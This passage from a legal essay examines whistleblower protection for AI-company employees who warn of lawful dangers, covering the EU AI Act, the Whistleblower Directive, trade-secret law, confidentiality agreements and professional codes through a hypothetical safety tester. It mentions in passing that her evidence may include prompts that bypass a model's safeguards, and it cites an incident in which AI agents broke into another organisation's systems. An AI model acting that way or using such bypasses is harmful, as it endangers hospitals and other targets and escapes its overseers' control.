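2. The danger is a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "cyber offence" among the risks that providers must address. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and an attack that works on one hospital could work on many.
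3. The company fails to mitigate the risk adequately, for instance because its safeguards are easy to bypass.
4. An employee has reasonable grounds to believe all of this and reports it to the company or an authority.

A company can still lawfully sell a model that could help an attacker. It breaks the law if it fails to deal with the risk, much as 3M did by failing to tell the EPA what it knew about PFOS. Article 55 goes further than the American chemicals law because it requires the company to reduce the risk as well as reveal information about it.

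This route also avoids much of the difficulty that unlikely catastrophes pose under a danger test. In the Directive, "very likely" describes the breach, not the harm. If the company is certain to release the model with inadequate safeguards, the breach is certain, even if the chance of an attack within a year is one in a thousand. The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a very severe harm can make up for a low probability. The Federal Circuit's test, taken literally, does not allow this.

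The third step is the weak point, because Article 55 does not specify how much mitigation is enough. Providers may rely on an official code of practice to show compliance. A company that had followed the code would argue that its employee merely disagreed with a judgement the law left to the company. She would not have to prove the company wrong, since a reasonable belief is enough, but a specialist who knew it had followed the code might struggle to show that her belief was reasonable.

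She would have a stronger case if her managers had left her results out of the test records. Providers must document their testing, and an authority can check whether a record is complete without deciding how dangerous the model is. Rich Purdy's allegation that 3M had sent the EPA an incomplete report could be checked in the same way.

The Commission's AI Office, which receives such reports, can also act on them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models, require companies to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask them to withdraw a model. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Most providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so for now an employee worried about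 an older model may have no breach to report.

### Models that the Act does not reach

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The Directive partly closes this gap because it also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. An employee who learns during testing that the company will soon release a model with poor safeguards can therefore report the expected breach. If the company has not decided whether to release the model, she probably can't.

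The exclusion does not apply to tests "in real world conditions". It is debatable whether an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face would count as such a test, because OpenAI's agents acted in the real world but the company had not set out to test them there.

Models that a company uses only internally are a harder case. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, whom the Act covers when they place a model on the EU market. Under one of the Act's recitals, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive on the Future of Life Institute's website, conclude that it is unclear whether reports about risks arising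 solely from internal use would qualify for protection.

An employee could argue that a company puts an AI system into service by using it internally, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". But that phrase applies to systems, and the systemic-risk duties apply to models. The company could also reply that it built the system solely for scientific research and development, which the Act excludes, though this would be hard to argue if its staff used the same system for ordinary office work.

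The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it still covers a model that a company sells to both an army and the public. Separately, the Directive does not affect the protection of classified information, so an employee whose evidence is classified can't count on the Directive's immunity, even if the breach falls within the Act.

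In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act but left the exclusions for research and national security unchanged (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments also postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, which delays some whistleblower protection. For example, software that decides which emergency patients to treat first is on the high-risk list, but until those duties apply, an employee who thinks it is dangerous will have to find a breach of some other rule, such as the law on medical devices, to be protected.

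### Employees outside the EU

The tester in California could send her memo to the AI Office, but the Directive would not stop her company from dismissing her for it. Koivula and Koch write that the Directive protects people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, and that someone based in the EU is covered even with a foreign contract. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) mentions only people whose contracts fall under EU law.

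Koivula and Koch are probably right about people who work in the EU. EU conflict-of-law rules let an employer and employee choose which law governs their contract, but that choice cannot remove the mandatory protections of the country where the employee usually works. If the Dublin colleague's contract specified Californian law, she should still have the mandatory protections of Irish law.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

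The AI Office opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI provider can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office should confirm receipt within seven working days and say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

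When the tool opened, the office invited a wider range of reports than the law protects. According to AIWI, it asked for information on possible violations and on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A lawful hazard fits the second category, but Article 87 protects only reports of infringements. The European Commission now asks for reports of "harmful practices or other violations to the AI Act", which is closer to the law but could still suggest that any harmful practice qualifies.

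Someone who reports a lawful hazard through the tool therefore has confidentiality but, at least under the Directive, no protection if that confidentiality fails. Anonymity also helps little when few people know the facts. If only the tester, her two colleagues and their managers had seen the hospital results, the company would have a short list of suspects. The Directive still protects an anonymous whistleblower whom the employer later identifies, but only if the report concerned a breach.

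AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, still sees value in it for people without legal protection, because specialist staff can assess a concern and reply even if it turns out not to be a violation. This is a fair point for someone in California, who would have no EU protection anyway. She could reduce the risk by first describing her concern in general terms, without company secrets, and asking whether the office could handle it.

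Neither the Commission's page on the tool nor its August 2026 notice on enforcement gives the number of reports received. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much insiders use the tool or whether a report has led to action against a company.

### National laws and the Commission's evaluation

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. But Article 87 relies on the Whistleblower Directive to protect people who report breaches of the Act, and directives do not normally impose duties on private employers by themselves. An employee who sues a private company will usually need a national whistleblower law that covers breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch warned that some countries might be slow to update their laws. Such a delay should matter little in Ireland, where the law also protects reports that someone has broken almost any legal obligation.

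All 27 member states have now passed laws to implement the Directive, but in April the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) judged that none fully complied with it. The Commission had taken several countries to court, and some received large fines for passing their laws late, but it had not yet acted against any country over the content of its law.

The Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how well it works and whether it should cover more areas of law. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation in August 2025 and took answers to a questionnaire until 22 April 2026. The work was still under way on 27 November, when national experts met in Brussels to discuss preliminary findings and statistics for 2024 and 2025, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju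 evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, by Slovenia's anti-corruption commission, the Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, consulted people in five countries for its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*. Many of them thought the directive's scope was too narrow, particularly on social and workplace issues. The committee also asked for systematic data on reports and their outcomes. The Commission has not proposed an amendment so far, and Nowers and Terracol think revising the directive could put existing protections at risk.

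Adding EU laws to the list would give employees more rules to cite, but it would not protect a warning about a danger that none of those rules covers. To protect such warnings, legislators would have to extend Article 5 to cover the "threats or harm to the public interest" that the recitals already mention. The main obstacle is that the Directive exists to help enforce EU law, and a report of lawful conduct can at most show where a law is needed.

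### The colleague in Dublin

In version A, if the release includes the EU, the Dublin colleague can describe her memo as a report of a breach of Article 55 that is very likely to occur. Although the invented case assumes that the company breaks no law, she can be wrong about the breach if she has reasonable grounds to expect one. Her test results, the planned release date and the managers' decision to overrule the tester would all help to show that she does. The company could not easily object that finding dangers was her job, because the Directive covers information acquired through work activities "irrespective of the nature of those activities".

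She could send the memo to the AI Office, since the Directive protects reports to EU bodies under the same conditions as reports to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but Ireland had not designated one for AI when they wrote. She could instead write to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

If the release were only days away, she might consider going to a newspaper, but she would have to show that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger. Her argument would be stronger if the company planned to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that anyone could use to run a copy, because the company could never recall them. If customers could use the model only through the company's own servers, the company could withdraw it after a warning from the AI Office, so a court might ask why she had not gone to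 the Office first.

Irish law might protect her memo as a warning of danger even if Article 55 did not apply. The main advantage of alleging a breach of EU law is that the AI Office could then examine the model and require better safeguards.

In version B, Article 55 may not apply. Because no release is planned, she could not call a future breach very likely, and she would depend on the disputed argument that the duty covers internal use. She could fall back on the Irish danger test, but like her London colleague, she would have difficulty showing a likely danger. The legal uncertainty helps her slightly, because she can more easily show reasonable grounds for believing that the AI Act covers internal models while specialists consider the question open. If the Commission or a court ruled that it does not, she would lose that argument for any later report.

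## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and the public-interest defence

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects workers from lawsuits as well as dismissal if they reveal secrets to report a breach of EU law. Many other whistleblower laws protect only the worker's job. Under those laws, a company can still sue an employee for disclosing its information, even after she has left, as Brown & Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand.

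A person sued for disclosing confidential information about a hazard usually relies on some form of the public-interest defence. English judges accepted in the 1980s that this defence does not require wrongdoing by the owner of the secret. The main American exception still requires a suspected breach of law.

### How a company sues

The company's simplest claim is for breach of contract, where the employee signed a confidentiality agreement and disclosed something it covered. In England she can also owe a duty of confidence without having signed anything. Under the usual test, from *Coco v A N Clark* (1969), the company must show that the information was confidential, that she received it in circumstances that obliged her to keep it confidential, and that she used or disclosed it without permission. A test result that a safety engineer sees at work will almost always meet the first two conditions.

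Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can also sue someone who discloses its trade secret in breach of a duty to keep it. A court can order her to stop and to pay for the company's losses, plus up to twice that amount if she acted wilfully and maliciously. Prosecution is less likely, because the federal crime of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and a person who confidentially warns a public authority rarely has that intent.

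The company may care less about damages than about an injunction, a court order forbidding further disclosure. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within days, long before the question of whether the warning was justified is decided at trial, and anyone who disobeys it risks prison for contempt. If only a regulator has read the memo, the company has probably lost little money, but the employee may still face large legal bills.

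### From "iniquity" to faulty breath tests

English judges have long refused to protect some secrets. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing its business dealings, and he replied that it had been cheating its customers. The judge reasoned that if an employer told his clerk he would falsify sales notes and ordered him to keep quiet, the clerk could resign and tell the customers, because there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity".

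Iniquity then meant something like fraud or crime, so the defence resembled an illegality test. The Court of Appeal widened it in *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill* (1967). A laundry company's sales manager resigned and gave company documents to a newspaper, saying that the company had failed to register agreements as competition law required. Lord Denning held that the defence covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, not only crime and fraud. He added that the disclosure should normally go to someone with a proper interest in the information, such as the police or the registrar of such agreements, and only sometimes to the press.

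The Court of Appeal extended the defence to lawful hazards in *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans* (1984). Lion made the Intoximeter, which police used to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Two former employees gave the press four internal documents indicating faults that could have led to wrongful convictions. Lion obtained a temporary injunction against them and the *Daily Express*. Nobody disputed that the documents were confidential or accused Lion of serious misconduct.

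Lion argued that only misconduct could excuse a breach of confidence. Lord Justice Griffiths saw "no sensible reason" for that limit. He thought judges had spoken of iniquity only because most earlier cases involved disgraceful or criminal behaviour. Lord Justice Stephenson accepted that there was no proof that anyone had been wrongly convicted, but the documents raised a serious question about the liberty of an unknown number of people. The court lifted the injunction.

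Stephenson also urged caution because the public is curious about many things it does not need to know, newspapers profit from publishing them, and an informant should sometimes go to the police or another responsible body instead. He did not think the informant's motive mattered.

The warning looked weaker after June 1985, when the Home Secretary published a forensic report on the machines and told Parliament that they were "fundamentally acceptable" (Hansard, 1985). This didn't undermine the ruling, because the court had decided whether the public should hear the evidence, not whether the machines were faulty. The ruling allowed publication before a trial but did not settle whether the former employees owed Lion damages.

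In the tester's case too, the company has broken no law and the people at risk are strangers. The main difference is that publishing the Intoximeter's faults could not make the machine more dangerous, whereas publishing a way round her model's safeguards could help an attacker.

### Telling and taking

English courts are much less tolerant of employees who take documents. In *Payone GmbH v Jerry Kofi Logo* (2023), a former employee of a German payments company had sent about 150 emails from his work account to his personal accounts. He passed some material to regulators in Germany and Britain and some to a charity's press address. In May 2023 a High Court judge temporarily barred him from using the company's confidential information, but let him go on disclosing it to listed regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority and the Health and Safety Executive.

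A different judge later granted a final injunction. According to Littleton Chambers, a group of London barristers, he wrote that courts will not approve of employees helping themselves to documents even for "anticipated regulatory issues or protected disclosures". The barristers treat this as going further than earlier decisions.

Logo's case was a poor test for whistleblowers because he represented himself and had taken material far beyond what a regulator needed. An employee who copied one relevant page might fare better. Someone who writes a memo from her own knowledge is still safer than someone who forwards the company's test logs.

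### Official secrets

The defence doesn't extend to official secrets. David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997, and prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act 1989. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act gave him no public-interest defence. Current and former members of the security services commit an offence if they disclose information about their work without authority, and the prosecution need not prove any harm.

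The judges thought this was compatible with freedom of expression because Shayler could have taken his concerns to designated officials, asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a public-interest defence. Parliament replaced older espionage laws in 2023 but left the 1989 Act unchanged.

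The Act also applies to civil servants and government contractors who make damaging disclosures about subjects such as defence and intelligence. It could apply to an AI company's employee if the company did classified testing for the government.

### The EU Trade Secrets Directive

Under Article 5 of the EU's 2016 trade secrets directive, a court must dismiss a company's claim if the defendant disclosed the secret to exercise the right to freedom of expression and information. The same applies if she revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, or was protecting a legitimate interest recognised by EU or national law.

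The Trade Secrets Directive lists misconduct and wrongdoing separately from illegal activity, so presumably they can include lawful conduct, but it defines neither term. A company that had followed its own safety policy would say it had done nothing wrong, and an employee who disagreed would have to persuade a judge that releasing a dangerous product was misconduct in itself. Her purpose would also matter, whereas motives are irrelevant under the Whistleblower Directive.

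The freedom of expression exception may therefore serve her better, since it doesn't mention wrongdoing. Its scope depends largely on the European Convention on Human Rights, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives freedom of expression the same meaning as the Convention does.

### Guja and Heinisch

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Britain and Ireland, and its Article 10 protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights gave its fullest ruling on how Article 10 applies to warnings about lawful conduct in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), which builds on two earlier cases.

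Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, was dismissed for giving a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians had interfered in a criminal case against police officers. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that his dismissal had violated Article 10 and set out six criteria for later cases: whether the employee had another effective way to raise the matter, how strong the public interest in the information was, whether the information was authentic, how much the disclosure harmed the employer, whether the employee acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was.

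Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse for elderly patients at a state-owned care company in Berlin, complained to managers about staff shortages and then filed a criminal complaint for fraud, which prosecutors dropped. The company dismissed her. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour even though no one had proved a crime, mainly because the public had a strong interest in hearing about poor care for vulnerable people.

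### Raphaël Halet and the Luxembourg tax rulings

Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which obtained advance tax rulings for multinational companies. In these rulings, the tax authorities agreed how they would treat a planned transaction. The arrangements were highly favourable to the companies and legal in Luxembourg.

An auditor, whom the judgment calls A.D., copied 45,000 pages the day before he left PwC in 2010 and later gave them to a journalist. After a television programme drew on them in 2012, Halet offered the same journalist more documents and handed over 14 tax returns and two covering letters. Some of these appeared in a second programme in 2013, and an association of journalists published all 16 in November 2014 as part of the "Luxleaks" files.

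PwC dismissed Halet that December. In a settlement, it limited its claim against him to one euro, but he had to let it register a €10 million mortgage on his assets. A criminal court then gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine for offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. The appeal court kept only the fine. It accepted that he had acted in good faith and that whistleblowers could reveal lawful conduct, but it found that his documents contained no essential new information and that the harm to PwC outweighed their value. A.D., whose documents had started the debate, was eventually acquitted of giving them to the journalist.

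Halet first lost in Strasbourg, where a chamber of the court found no violation in May 2021, as the law firm De Bandt recounts. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber found a violation by 12 votes to 5 and awarded him €15,000 plus €40,000 for his costs. His legal battle lasted more than ten years, according to Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2023) in *Halet v Luxembourg*.

### What the Grand Chamber decided

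The majority described three kinds of information that a whistleblower may reveal, and said that the public interest in disclosure usually decreases from one to the next:

1. Unlawful acts.
2. Acts that are legal but "reprehensible".
3. Matters that cause a public controversy about whether they harm the public interest.

The descending order is not absolute. Information about lawful conduct can be "particularly important", and the judges gave Heinisch's warning about poor care as an example. They also accepted that a private company's conduct can be a matter of public interest.

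Two other points help people who warn of lawful hazards. Courts normally expect employees to tell their superiors first, but the majority saw no use in Halet asking PwC to stop a legal practice that was its normal business. In such cases, employees may go directly outside the company, and to the media where necessary. The information does not have to be new, because it may take several warnings before anyone acts.

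Courts had previously weighed the public interest against harm to the employer, but the Grand Chamber told them to consider all the harm that a disclosure causes, including harm to customers and the public. This change could count against a whistleblower. In Halet's case it meant adding the theft of data, the breach of professional secrecy and the damage to PwC's clients. The majority still found that the public interest in multinational companies' tax practices outweighed the harm. PwC's turnover had grown after one difficult year, and the judges saw no proof of lasting damage.

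Four of the five dissenters, in a joint opinion, objected mainly to the third category, arguing that almost anything could fall into it, even a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. They thought a journalist might publish such facts, but a doctor or bank employee who leaked them should expect punishment. They also thought it unfair to fault Luxembourg's judges for not applying criteria the majority had only just revised. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, also rejected the third category.

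None of the five dissenting judges in Halet v Luxembourg argued that lawful but reprehensible conduct should fall outside the protection, though the four who wrote jointly noted that it is harder to identify than illegality. Their complaint about uncertainty is fair, because the court refused to define a whistleblower and decides each case on its facts. An employee therefore has to guess how judges will weigh the interests years later. She may also have to lose in every national court first, because the Strasbourg court hears complaints against governments, not companies.

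### American trade secret law

The American exception for confidential reports to an official or a lawyer is clearer and narrower. It blocks claims under federal and state trade secret law, but as LawAI explains, the employee must act "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The word "suspected" gives some room for error, and an employee who is unsure whether her company has broken the law can ask a lawyer. But if the lawyer finds no violation, she can't safely take the same facts to an agency as a warning of danger.

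Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or refer to a policy that does. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they failed to notify. The notice is meant to encourage reporting, but someone who reads that she may report suspected crimes could reasonably conclude that she must keep quiet about everything else.

The immunity also does not necessarily end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the case proceed because the court did not yet have enough facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

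Judges could recognise a wider defence themselves. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarises American law, suggested in its 1995 *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* that courts would probably excuse the disclosure of a trade secret relevant to public health or safety. That would cover lawful hazards, much as *Lion Laboratories* does. But the Restatement does not bind courts, so an employee who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk.

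### Contracts against public policy

American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy because enforcing it would harm the public. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a well owner hired a surveying company and required it to keep its results secret. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the company told the neighbour. The owner sued the company and lost, because the court would not enforce an agreement to hide what looked like theft.

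Judges have been less sympathetic to employees who take more than they need. Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a subsidiary of the defence company General Dynamics, copied about 11 gigabytes of files to support a claim that her employer had defrauded the government. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but held that it could not excuse such indiscriminate copying.

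These cases concerned suspected wrongdoing, but the general rule does not require a breach of law. Under another of the American Law Institute's restatements, a court weighs the interest in enforcing a promise against the public policy that enforcement would violate. A judge could therefore refuse to enforce an agreement against someone who had warned of deaths. But the judge would want to find that policy in a statute or an earlier decision, and there may be none for a hazard that nobody has regulated.

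### A rule against silencing agreements

An employee's contract can deter her from speaking even before any lawsuit. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids any action to impede someone from telling the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

A company can break the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers even if it silences nobody. The first case, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering company that had told witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent as a result, but KBR paid a $130,000 penalty.

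Enforcement has since increased. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 32 cases about impeding reports by November 2024. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) reports that 11 of them came in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year, and that the largest penalty was $18 million. The SEC may find that pace hard to maintain. About 18% of its employees left in a single fiscal year, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

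For its report on whistleblowers, GAO interviewed four agencies and six organisations that advise employees or companies. Most of the specialists said broad or unclear agreements discourage people from reporting. They said that courts would probably not enforce the broadest agreements, but that employees may not know this. Two also said the cost of a lawyer can deter people, since an employee may need one just to learn what her agreement allows.

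These opinions come from a small group that GAO chose, so they don't show how many people keep quiet. But they are consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where hundreds of people may have signed exit agreements whose terms no court had tested.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that refusing to enforce an agreement helps only people who have already spoken, whereas Rule 21F-17 also helps people still deciding whether to speak. But the rule covers only securities law. A company can comply by adding a sentence that lets staff contact the SEC about violations, and still forbid them to tell any official about a lawful danger.

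Other agencies have weaker tools. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, says that contracts impeding its investigations are unenforceable. But GAO found that the commission does not act directly against such contracts and cannot protect informants from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration will not approve a retaliation settlement that restricts future reports to the government.

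### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a competitor's employee and obtain the competitor's algorithms or model weights. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research that others could copy.

Secrecy also protects the public. A tester's evidence that a model can help disable hospital networks may include the prompts that got past its safeguards. If she published them, an attacker could use them the same day. Even if she said only that the model can do this, criminals and foreign governments would know which model to try. The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria faced some of the same risk, but few of their readers could have built the organisms.

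This argument is strong against publication but much weaker against a confidential report. An agency needs to know how the safeguards fail, and it will not use that knowledge against hospitals. LawAI's proposal for a designated government office would use this difference. The *Payone* injunction similarly let a former employee write to regulators but not to the public.

Reporting to a confidential government office reduces the danger of disclosure but does not remove it, because government systems also leak and attackers break into them. An office with no power over lawful conduct may take no action on the report. The employee would then need another recipient, and the case for some public disclosure would be stronger. She could often warn the public that a model is dangerous without publishing the method, though her employer might claim that even the warning reveals a trade secret.

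It is doubtful whether the bare conclusion that a product is dangerous should count as a trade secret, since competitors would gain little from it. Detailed test results or a method of bypassing the product's safeguards could help a competitor improve its own product. The fact that managers rejected a safety warning would mainly embarrass the company, but a broad confidentiality agreement would still cover it.

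### The tester in California

If the tester sends her memo to a public authority, her company could sue her for breach of contract and for disclosing trade secrets. The federal immunity probably wouldn't protect her in either version, because she doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. A company can therefore use trade secret law against a critic more easily when it has followed the rules.

In version A, if the company planned to release the model in Europe without adequate safeguards, she might instead rely on a suspected future breach of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The American statute does not expressly limit "law" to American law, but it protects disclosures to federal, state and local officials and to lawyers, not to the EU's AI Office. She would have to report the suspected breach to one of these officials or a lawyer and hope that a court accepted the untested argument that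 "law" includes European law.

Her best protection is to take and disclose as little as possible. She could describe the danger in general terms, leave out the prompts and test logs, copy nothing, and see a lawyer before writing to anyone. The company would then find it hard to identify a trade secret in the memo or prove a loss, though it could still rely on the contract and, if the contract allowed it, threaten her shares. Disclosing under a subpoena would be safer still, but someone else would have to issue it.

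Version B is more complicated. Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, and anything they can readily discover by legitimate means is no longer a trade secret. If the model never leaves the company, its abilities may stay secret indefinitely, so even her general description could reveal something valuable.

### Her colleagues in London and Dublin

The London colleague has a much better defence to a lawsuit. Under *Lion Laboratories* she does not have to show that her employer did anything wrong. If she sent the memo in confidence to the AI Security Institute, a judge would probably find that the recipient was responsible, the risk to life was serious and the harm to the company was small. She might still lose her job and have a weak basis for challenging the dismissal, because British employment law, unlike the law of confidence, has an official list of recipients.

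*Halet* would also support her. Releasing a model after a warning that it could lead to about 30 deaths is easier to call reprehensible than arranging a client's taxes. The company would reply that its managers had simply judged the safeguards differently, which might move the case into the weaker third category. The company would have a stronger argument if she gave a newspaper the method of attack, because the court would then count the risk to hospitals as a harm she had caused. In version B, the balance would probably favour a confidential report to an authority because so few people know about the danger. Public disclosure would be harder to justify while no outsider has access to the model.

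The Dublin colleague is the best protected of the three. Section 14 of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act bars civil claims, except for defamation, over a protected disclosure. Under the Act, a warning about lawful conduct can be a protected disclosure. If her memo met the Act's conditions, she would not need to argue that her employer's conduct was misconduct under the Trade Secrets Directive. In version B she would first have to show a likely danger. If she failed, she would have to rely on the Directive's freedom of expression exception in Article 5, which depends on an uncertain balancing of interests.

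## Professional duties and dismissal against public policy

Lawyers and doctors have stricter duties of secrecy than most employees, but the rules of their professions also set out when they may or must disclose information. Many of these rules depend on how serious a danger is, whether or not anyone has broken the law. These professionals may therefore be freer than other employees to warn about a lawful hazard, and may even have a duty to do so. Whether they can keep their jobs afterwards is a separate question, which American courts have dealt with mainly through a claim for dismissal against public policy. This claim lets at-will employees sue if the reason for their dismissal harms the public.

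### How four professions treat warnings

| Who | Does the duty permit or oblige disclosure? | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Obliges them to notify an appropriate authority if managers overrule them and life is at risk | Professional societies and, for licence holders, state boards | Expulsion or loss of licence |
| Members of the main computing society | Obliges them to report signs of risk, and accepts that going further may be necessary | The society | Loss of membership |
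| Lawyers | In most states, permits disclosure to prevent death or serious injury | State courts and bar authorities | Suspension or disbarment for revealing too much, but usually nothing for silence |
| Psychotherapists | In California and many other states, obliges them to protect people whom a patient threatens | Courts, when victims or their families sue | Damages |

Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, engineers must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If managers overrule an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, she must notify her employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate", even if she cannot identify a breach of law. The code normally forbids her to reveal an employer's information without consent, but it makes an exception for disclosures that the code itself requires.

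The society can discipline only its members. Many state boards that license engineers have adopted similar duties, and these boards can revoke licences. But many states, including California, let manufacturers employ engineers without licences, so most American engineers never come under a board's authority.

The Association for Computing Machinery adopted its current code of ethics in 2018. Members must report signs of risks that might cause harm, and if leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The code also warns that misguided reports can do harm. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) describes a section on machine learning that calls for "extraordinary" care. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should keep reassessing them or not deploy the system. Releasing an AI model could therefore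 breach the code even if it is legal.

The ACM considers complaints only against its own members, and someone who leaves or never joins can still work for an AI company. Don Gotterbarn, who led the work on its code of ethics, told Xconomy that discipline under the 1992 version "didn't happen a lot" and that the aim now was dialogue.

Most American states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rule on client confidentiality. The model rule lets a lawyer reveal confidential information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", even if no crime is involved. The association gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. California's rule allows disclosure only to prevent criminal acts.

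A lawyer who is permitted to disclose a danger can still choose not to. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), lawyers defending a driver learned from their own medical expert that the young man suing their client had a life-threatening aneurysm. They settled the case without telling the young man. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the settlement to be reopened, but it found that no rule had required the lawyers to warn him.

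Psychotherapists' duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley campus that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police detained Poddar briefly, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

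That duty depends on the therapist's relationship with the patient, and a safety tester has no such relationship with a future hacker. It also requires an identifiable victim. In 1980 the same court refused to hold a county liable for failing to warn a neighbourhood about a youth the county had released, although he had threatened to kill an unnamed child there. The tester could not name the hospital patients at risk either.

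### The BART engineers

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system was to run automatically controlled trains around San Francisco at up to 80 miles an hour. Three of its engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, thought that nobody was properly supervising the contractors who built and tested the control equipment. Starting in 1969, Hjortsvang sent his superiors five memos. In one report he predicted that a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average once the system was in full operation. Managers responded vaguely and warned Blankenzee not to become a "troublemaker", according to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*.

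In November 1971 the three engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a BART board member, who later told the press. The board backed the managers by a large majority in February 1972. The managers then worked out who had spoken to Helix and dismissed the engineers in early March without written reasons. According to Friedlander's *The Case of the Three Engineers vs. BART*, Hjortsvang said that the general manager accused them of disloyalty.

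On 2 October, three weeks after passenger service began, a short circuit corrupted a speed command, and a train accelerated when it should have slowed. It overran Fremont station, injuring several people. Experts who examined the system for the state senate confirmed that its engineering was poor.

Bruder held an engineering licence and had asked the California Society of Professional Engineers for help before the board voted. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest and sent a report to the state senate. Some of its officers then claimed that the local chapter responsible for the investigation had acted unethically, citing a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. The society soon dropped out of the dispute, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms building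 BART, according to Unger's *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*.

The three engineers sued for $885,000. In January 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, filed a brief urging the court to treat a duty to protect public safety as an implied term of every engineer's contract, so that dismissing an engineer for honouring it would be a breach. BART soon offered a settlement, reportedly of $75,000. The engineers accepted because they needed the money and had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they were not behind Helix's intervention. As a result, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument.

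### Geary and the steel pipe

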